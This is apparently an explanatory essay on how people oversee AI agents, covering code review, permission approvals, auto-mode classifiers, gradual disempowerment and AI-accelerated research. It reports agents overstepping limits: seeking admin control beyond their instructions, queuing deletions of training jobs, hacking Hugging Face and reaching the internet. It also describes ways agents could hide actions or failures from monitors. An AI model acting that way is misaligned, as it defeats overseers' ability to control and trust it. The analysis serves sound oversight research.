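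Random patrols can sacrifice few discoveries, but they can be slow to reveal differences between districts. Suppose the officer tosses a coin to choose her district on one day in ten. In 1,000 days she makes about 50 random patrols in each district and, if crime is equal, finds about ten crimes in each. If North really had three times as much crime, she would expect to find 15 there and five in the other district, and would have found about five fewer crimes by ignoring the records on those 100 days. Smaller differences take far longer to detect. A force would need about 15,000 random patrols in each district to have an 80% chance of telling a crime rate of 10% from one of 11% at the usual 5% significance level. With 300 officers who each patrolled at random on one day in ten, that would take 1,000 days.

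## How people supervise AI agents at work

Software engineers were the first to use AI agents on a large scale, and their work leaves detailed records of who wrote, checked and approved each change. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions that agents take through the company's public interface. An engineer can check an agent while it works, by approving or interrupting its actions, and again when it hands over finished code. Many engineers now skip the first check, and at one company that doubled its output, the second has become less thorough too.

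### Code review at a company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before merging it into the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests from the company's 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

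The company did not reach its target until the tenth month. An active developer opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. Total pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median length of a change had also risen, from 35 lines to 61.

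For every 100 pull requests before the mandate, there were 310 in April 2026, and AI reviewers took over much of the extra work. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

| What human reviewers did | Before | April 2026 |
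|---|---|---|
| Wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Nothing | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more changes, but the number of changes that no person reviewed grew ninefold. Approving a change without comment isn't always careless, since some changes are trivial. But the median reviewer still left comments in about three reviews a month while their approvals without comment roughly doubled, which suggests that they had no extra time for careful reading.

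The reviewers' problem was that they had too much code of every kind to read. They don't seem to have trusted AI-written code enough to approve it without scrutiny. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, people were as likely to review the AI-written ones as the others. Reviewers wrote about 9% more comments on the AI-written pull requests, which also took about 20% longer to get from the first review to the merge.

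The thinner review did not cause an obvious collapse in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes weren't followed by an unusual number of bug fixes within two weeks. The company merged 85% of pull requests, down from 91%, but the merge rate is weak evidence about quality because lenient reviewers merge more. The reversal rate is better evidence, but it includes only mistakes that somebody noticed and undid, and a security flaw can go unnoticed for years.

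The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. Or perhaps human reviewers never caught many serious bugs, or the new bugs hadn't been found yet. Planting known errors in the code, as Reid and colleagues suggest for other kinds of review, would help show which explanation is right.

He and colleagues' main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase in the company's output. They treat this as an upper bound for other companies because this one paid for AI tools without any limit per developer and had many new code projects, where the gains were largest. They also can't be sure how much of the increase AI caused, since developers chose when to start using it.

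Published code shows a more uneven decline in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers projects from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that had no trace of AI, both before and after coding agents came into use. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this difference disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor. A few prolific contributors whose work gets little review probably account for the gap.

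Human review was least common among "fleet operators", people who run many agents. The share of their pull requests that a human reviewed fell below 30%. But that share was already about 50% in early 2024, before they had such agents, and it fell only to 40% in projects that stayed active throughout. Part of the low rate therefore reflects who these people are and which projects they started.

### Much more code, a few more releases

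Most of the extra code that developers write with AI tools doesn't lead to extra finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) counted the commits (saved changes to code) of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Commits rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, by 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180% with agents that work on their own. According to MIT Sloan, the developers started only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. Four large app stores had moderately more new apps, but total app use didn't rise.

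Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In the standard formula for such a process, this elasticity gives an exponent of (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. If AI effort A and human effort H matter equally and both start at 1, output is

(½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

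Raising AI effort (A) to 2.8, which matches the 180% rise in commits, increases output by 24%. Unlimited AI effort would increase it by no more than 26%. But if people also put in 50% more effort, output would rise by 80%. The equal weights are only an illustration, though the 24% increase is close to the 30% rise in releases.

Review is one of these human steps, along with deciding what to build and finding people who want it, and the estimate doesn't separate them. To the extent that review is the bottleneck, the machines have to wait for reviewers. A company can then publish more either by adding reviewers or by publishing some code without human review, and the company with the mandate did some of both.

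### Approving, interrupting and looking away

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before each action unless they changed the settings. According to Anthropic, people with fewer than 50 sessions of experience switched off all approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving every step and watch for trouble instead.

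The reasons for interrupting only partly support that view. People most often stepped in to supply missing information or a correction (32%) or because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). The other common reasons were that they had enough help already, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. These interruptions show that users pay attention to whether they are getting what they want, but not that they would notice a dangerous action that left the result looking fine.

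Half of all agent turns last less than about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes in January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in October 2025. A user who checks only when the agent stops may therefore learn of a mistake 45 minutes late.

People seem to check agents less when the work is harder. In a sample of almost a million actions through Anthropic's public interface, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions from the simplest tasks and 67% of those from complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, but that is still about 8,000. Claude, Anthropic's own AI model, assigned all these labels by looking at each action in isolation, so it could miss a person who checked the work later.

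Agents can make up for some of the gaps in human supervision by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This reduces the overseer's work if the agent asks at the right moments, though Anthropic acknowledges that it may not.

Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported less reassuring figures. Users approve 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. But users reject 39% of the whole plans that the agent presents. The agent presents a plan once, before the work, and it concerns what the user wants, whereas permission requests can come hundreds of times a day. Checking 200 of them properly, at 30 seconds each, would take an hour and 40 minutes.

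### A dangerous command among the routine ones

An approval rate of 97% could mean that nearly all the commands were safe or that nobody was reading them. To find out, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no real effect.

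The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which an AI classifier checks each action and blocks those it classifies as harmful. The classifier blocked 89% of the commands.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

Adding a tester to the classifier would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, where they were most needed. If their errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed instead of six.

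The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Even the early figure is far below the laboratory searches for rare targets, in which people found about 70% of them. Those participants only had to search, while a programmer who gets a permission request is usually thinking about her program.

These results probably exaggerate how careless people are at work. The testers were in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, and someone who could lose a month's work might read more closely. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so a fair comparison would also include the share of safe commands that the testers and the classifier each refused.

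Records of real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so those with riskier work may have preferred manual approval, and because an AI model graded the harm.

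Anthropic also commissioned outside tests of deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, wrote attacks meant to get past the classifier, which missed 12% of them at first and 7% after improvements. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. None of its 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's recent models without the classifier, so the result is better evidence about the models than about the classifier. The 720 attempts also came from only 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. Even if 4% of all such scenarios could succeed, a set of 72 would contain none of them about one time in twenty.

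Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that constant requests for approval don't keep people safe. But he points out that the classifier let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection (Willison, 2026). He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. This oversight happens in advance, so it works even if neither the person nor the classifier notices the attack.

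Anthropic had a commercial reason to find that its classifier was safer, since customers get more done when the agent doesn't wait for them. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking a person for approval. Cybersyn's designers had a similar rule for passing unsolved problems up to the next level.

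Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. At the company Nuro, research agents run overnight and engineers review their finished pull requests in the morning. Human oversight then depends mostly on that review, which weakened at the company with the mandate.

### Harm that no single action reveals

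A check on each action works best when one action does the damage. Anthropic gives three examples from its own offices:

- An agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public website.
- Another tried to shut down a large number of processes and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors.
- A third had instructions to set up read-only access to billing records and tried to obtain full administrative control.

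The classifier blocked each action before it took effect, so no overseer had to catch up afterward. Someone who read the log an hour later could have withdrawn the administrative rights, but could not have recalled a report that strangers had already copied. The company chose to publish these successes, and they don't show how many harmful actions the classifier missed.

Other failures build up from actions that look harmless individually. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small office vending machine for about a month. The agent found suppliers and stocked what employees asked for, but it lost money because it sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to anyone who pressed for them. A person approving each sale might have seen nothing wrong, but a weekly profit-and-loss statement would have revealed the problem.

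Anthropic repeated the experiment with better models and a second AI agent that supervised the first as chief executive, and the results in its own offices improved substantially. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. Employees there were journalists testing a novelty, so they may have tried harder than ordinary customers to exploit it. Still, the good results in Anthropic's offices were a poor guide to how the system would perform with a different group of users.

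European law may not require anyone to oversee some of the AI agents used at work. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents are AI systems under the EU's AI Act, but not necessarily high-risk ones. Article 14's rules on human oversight apply only to high-risk systems, and a general-purpose coding agent or an agent that runs a vending machine doesn't obviously fit any of the listed high-risk categories.

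### Whether agents wear out their overseers

Tired testers could recover after a break, but supervising agents may also do lasting damage. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument has four steps:

1. Agents produce plans, explanations and actions faster than people can review them, and their interfaces give people little help.
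2. People respond with shortcuts. Experienced developers may assume that an agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct because it passes its tests.
3. As they do less of the work themselves, they lose the skill and knowledge they need to spot mistakes.
4. If developers train later agents on users' approvals, the agents learn to produce work that tired people approve.

The first two steps have good support. In the tester study, attention fell within a session, and at the company with the mandate, people commented on a smaller share of the code. Users do seem to examine plans, given the 39% rejection rate, but relying on the plan as a shortcut can still fail because an agent can depart from what they approved.

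The evidence for the third step is less direct, because it comes mostly from people who use AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, and not from people whose job is to check the AI's work. A reviewer who reads unfamiliar code all day might learn from it. Mitchell and colleagues can reply that the user of an agent usually has both roles, since she wants the task finished and must also judge whether each step is safe. Rest may restore her attention, but it won't restore a lost skill, which takes practice without AI.

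The fourth step is a possible feedback loop that nobody has yet measured. Suppose users approve an agent's work 85% of the time when it lists its doubts and 97% of the time when it doesn't. Training that rewards approval will favour leaving the doubts out, even if the work is identical. Users then see fewer warnings and get less practice at judging them. As with the police records, the system would partly produce the information people use to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could hide its failures there.

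Their remedies include many that need no constant vigilance:

- An overseer writes down her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation.
- The agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all of it together, so that she can judge related changes at once.
- The employer plants known errors and gives her a break or more training if she misses them.
- Someone who doesn't benefit from the result approves it.
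- The employer stops rewarding reviewers for volume.

By contrast, the company with the mandate measured success in merged pull requests, so a reviewer who took her time would have lowered the count. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest recording how long people spend on each review. They warn that an employer could use this for surveillance, and that a measure loses its value once people have a reason to manipulate it. For example, a reviewer could leave the window open while doing something else.

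Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections, including that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that judging a page of search results is much easier than authorising a series of actions while they happen, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. This is plausible, but it relies partly on personal accounts of boredom and on a brain-imaging study of essay writers. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users suggests that people adapt somewhat, though perhaps not in ways that help them catch dangerous actions.

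Mitchell and colleagues partly accept another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but they note that people seldom study explanations in detail and may trust a wrong answer more because it comes with an explanation. They also say nobody has shown that better-behaved AI will make oversight unnecessary, and that training AI on human approval can't produce such behavior if people approve carelessly.

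The tester study is harder for them to answer. If a classifier catches 89% of dangerous commands and a person catches 14%, people might remain far behind even with much better attention. Their own list includes automatic checks for things that need no judgement, so they don't have to defend constant permission requests. The remaining disagreement is about how people should use the attention this frees. An employer can use it for fewer and better reviews or, like the company with the mandate, for more code.

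### Reviewers who never learn what their work changed

The eight tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant had little of this time pressure, since they could choose when to read its conversations. Faas and colleagues found that the tutors were mostly content with the workload and their freedom in how to do the work. But the work wasn't stimulating enough, and it gave them too little sense of mastery and too little connection with other people.

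In the final weeks, the tutors used an interface with six changes that made the work more interesting and sociable, but they were still unsure whether their corrections mattered. Faas and colleagues argue that no interface design can remove this doubt when an overseer's corrections have no visible effect on the system or its users.

That conclusion rests on one course and eight people, but it points to a drawback of auditing that the engineers' records don't show. Overseers also need feedback. The lecturer was reasonably cautious about acting on the tutors' comments, but as a result the tutors had to keep correcting the same mistakes by the assistant for most of the semester.

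## Feedback loops that run through whole institutions, including AI research

Nobody can switch off an economy or a field of research the way an engineer can switch off a coding agent. Some researchers argue that people could gradually lose the ability to steer such institutions even if no single machine fails. Nobody has seen this happen, so the case for it rests on argument. For AI research, where better models may help build better ones, there are also forecasts and some measurements, mostly from AI companies studying themselves.

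### Getting what is easy to measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave an early version of the argument. AI systems learn by trial and error, so they improve fastest at measurable goals. A company can measure its profit more easily than whether its customers are better off, and a police force can count reported crimes more easily than all the crimes committed.

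Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 600 of them. Software that runs the police force could cut the reports to 300 by preventing half of the burglaries, or by making the reporting form so tedious that half of the victims who would have reported give up. The mayor could not tell from the number of reports alone which had happened.

Christiano expects people to catch such tricks at first and improve their measures. Later, in his account, the systems become too complex for anyone to tell a real improvement from an apparent one, and a country that slows down to find out falls behind its rivals. This failure does not depend on AI systems seeking influence for themselves, but in the second half of the essay some of them do, which could end in a sudden breakdown.

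The argument depends on machines improving at satisfying measures faster than people improve at designing them. The mayor could ask a random sample of households about burglaries, as crime surveys in Britain and the United States do, and the trick with the form would fail. Christiano's conclusion would hold only if the software influenced the survey too.

### Institutions that no longer need people

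*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs people to staff his police. In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60% of GDP for over a century. If AI did most of this work, institutions could prosper without most people, and those people would lose much of their influence over institutions.

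In outline, the argument has six steps, and each depends on a further assumption.

| Step | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well | They do so largely because they depend on human work, and not only because of laws and morals |
| AI replaces people in most of this work | AI becomes better or cheaper at nearly everything, so people can't move into new jobs as they did after earlier inventions |
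| Organisations that keep people in charge lose to those that don't | Competition is strong, and no rule binds all the competitors |
| Institutions drift away from what people want | Votes, ownership and law can't make up for the lost influence |
| Drift in one institution spreads to the others | Companies can turn wealth into political power faster than voters can resist |
| People lose control for good | Nobody reverses the process while it is still possible |

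Some evidence for the first step comes from rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue. They need little tax from their citizens, so they can more easily ignore them. But Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, so dependence on taxpayers can't be the only thing that keeps a government responsive.

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to be too fast, too extensive and too complex for people to oversee. They also argue that companies that insisted on strict human oversight would lose business to those that didn't. Better oversight of each system wouldn't be enough, because every system could follow its instructions while the economy as a whole drifted away from human interests.

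Institutions may keep one another in check. Governments, for example, could tax AI companies and pay every citizen an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. This is a real danger, but it isn't inevitable. Pensioners also live on state payments, and politicians court them because they vote. The disagreement is about how long voters could still influence governments once they had no economic power.

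To detect the drift early, the paper proposes tracking measures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and how much money AI spends unsupervised. The paper also says nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

### The missing negative feedback

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios contain only positive feedback, with each loss of influence leading to the next and hardly anyone fighting back. He argues that people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. When customers fear that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank can fail even if it was sound. Workers who expect to lose their jobs to AI might strike or vote for restrictions years before AI could replace them.

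Local resistance has already slowed AI development, even though neighbours may care more about their electricity bills than about the future of human control. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

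*Gradual Disempowerment* does consider resistance, but it predicts that companies will weaken it by using their growing wealth to shape public opinion and policy. Neither paper measures whether resistance or corporate influence is stronger. Jedlička gives reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth and unopposed, but not to expect a good outcome, because he predicts serious social conflict.

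### When better models speed up research

AI research contains a smaller loop that people can partly measure. Developers use their models to write code and run experiments, which leads to better models that can do more of the research. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably cause an "intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues show that such a machine might not, because new ideas may become harder to find or some other input may run short.

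They ask whether progress could keep accelerating without any more staff or computers. Their answer depends on algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing a developer needs to train a model of a given ability. If efficiency triples, a third of the computing is enough. The calculation has three parts:

1. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so the paper assumes that tripling the effort triples the efficiency.
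2. Tripling the efficiency adds about 7.1 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests.
3. Each extra point makes research more productive by some percentage, which nobody has measured well.

The loop sustains itself only if those 7.1 points at least triple research effort again, so each point must add at least ln 3 / 7.1, or about 15%, to it.

The paper roughly estimates the actual figure at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. More recently, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

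A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. In the same model, these figures imply that each unit of progress from new staff or computers leads to a further 0.56 units, then about 0.3, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 units. Overseers could therefore face much faster progress even if the loop never sustains itself.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high, because it comes from the engineers' own judgement. But the gain per point may have risen recently, which an average over 16 points wouldn't show. If the whole gain had come with the last eight points, each would have added 17%, which is above the threshold. The paper finds ample evidence that the figure is increasing and doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

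### Human review as a bottleneck

AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost $50 million each, and AI can improve only one. Cutting the cost of that process by 90% would lower the total from $100 million to $55 million, but making it free would save only another $5 million. Progress would then be rapid at first and stall until somebody improved the other process. Cunningham and colleagues list experiments, data and computing power among the possible bottlenecks.

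The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more code. Careful review therefore slows the feedback loop as well as catching errors, so a developer in a hurry has a reason to review less.

Progress could also speed up only in tasks that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. AI research might then move much faster while the wider economy changed little. This resembles Christiano's worry about measurable goals, since nobody can quickly measure whether a new model is good for society.

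*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the loop by its gain and its delay, the time before an improvement in a model speeds up research. Developers need that time to train, test and deploy each new model, and overseers can use it too. If the pace of research doubled every six months, research would be 16 times as fast by the time a law that took two years had passed. Wiener had the opposite worry, that science moves too slowly for a scientist to see where her work leads.

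Forecasts differ widely. In a 2025 survey by the research organisation METR, experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth of effective computing (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would become three times as fast by 2029. Experienced forecasters gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast is more recent and concerns a different event, so it doesn't directly contradict the survey.

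### What Anthropic measured about itself

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works without any person. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. This is level 4, where AI completes most of a task from general instructions while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, where AI at least collaborates, and none was at level 5.

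A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

The rise is too large to dismiss, but the figure of 26% is less precise than it looks. One Claude model judged what another had found, so the two may have made the same mistakes. Anthropic could test this by having people rate a sample of the tasks independently. The jump may also exaggerate the change in ability, because about two-thirds of the work was at level 3, just below the threshold, and a modest improvement could move much of it over at once. The index also doesn't measure how much faster the research became, since an AI system might lead a quarter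 of the tasks and still leave the slowest ones to people.

Anthropic also published figures on supervision. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August, and they made over a billion decisions that month. At 30 seconds each, people would have needed more than eight million hours to check them. Instead, an automatic monitor screens every action before it takes effect, and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or some 21,000 in the month. A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks, and about 50 of those go to people.

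This is Cybersyn's escalation by exception on a far larger scale. People see only one flagged transcript in 2,000. Fifty cases a week is manageable, but the published figures don't show how many dangerous actions the filters miss.

Anthropic also reported that, in one week of July, safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research, and about 12% of the computing power for research that AI carried out. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* notes that these figures are conservative, because the company classified as capability work any work that helped safety and capability equally.

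### Proposals to slow the loop

If people can't check AI research any faster, developers could slow the research until human reviewers catch up. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a global mechanism to slow or pause the most advanced AI development, with a way for participants to verify that others had also slowed or paused. Verification matters because a company that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors.

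Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for government regulation and a broader industry slowdown in an essay that September. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports the responses. President Donald Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI also favoured a slower pace, but he and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia argued that companies would pace themselves safely. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said developers should rely on independent evaluators and advisers to make sure their models are safe.

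Trump's objection is the weakest, because AI agents had already broken into another company's computers that summer. The break-in shows a real problem of control, though it doesn't prove the larger fears right. Altman and Huang have a better case, since OpenAI chose to pause. But they need to explain why a company would slow down when nothing had visibly gone wrong and its rivals were continuing. Zuckerberg's proposal would improve overseers' understanding without giving them more time. If an evaluation takes three months and a developer releases a new model every two months, each evaluation will finish after a newer model is out.

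### How OpenAI's pauses ended

OpenAI first paused some of its training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In September, it paused training again, this time for its most capable models, because a research model had exploited a configuration mistake and got some access to the internet.

The second pause lasted less than a month. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, then fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. It also blocked internet access and resumed training on 1 October, but didn't announce that it had resumed until 23 October, so anyone outside the company who wanted to object would have found out three weeks late.

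Developers can therefore stop the loop, at least within one company and for a short time. OpenAI had the authority and the technical means to intervene, which many overseers in earlier cases lacked. But it paused only after something had gone wrong. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity involving its agents. An automatic safeguard could halt training as soon as a model reached the internet without permission, but it would work only for events that someone had foreseen.

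A pause helps only if people use it to catch up. OpenAI repaired specific safeguards, and its agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk. But because they hadn't released a new version, the correction protected hardly anyone for eight months.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's own safeguards are now adequate. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several new weaknesses they had found in the company's internal system earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, so an overseer who relied on the monitor's records would have seen nothing unusual. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood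 had not verified this. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access similar to its own employees', which could let them check such repairs themselves.
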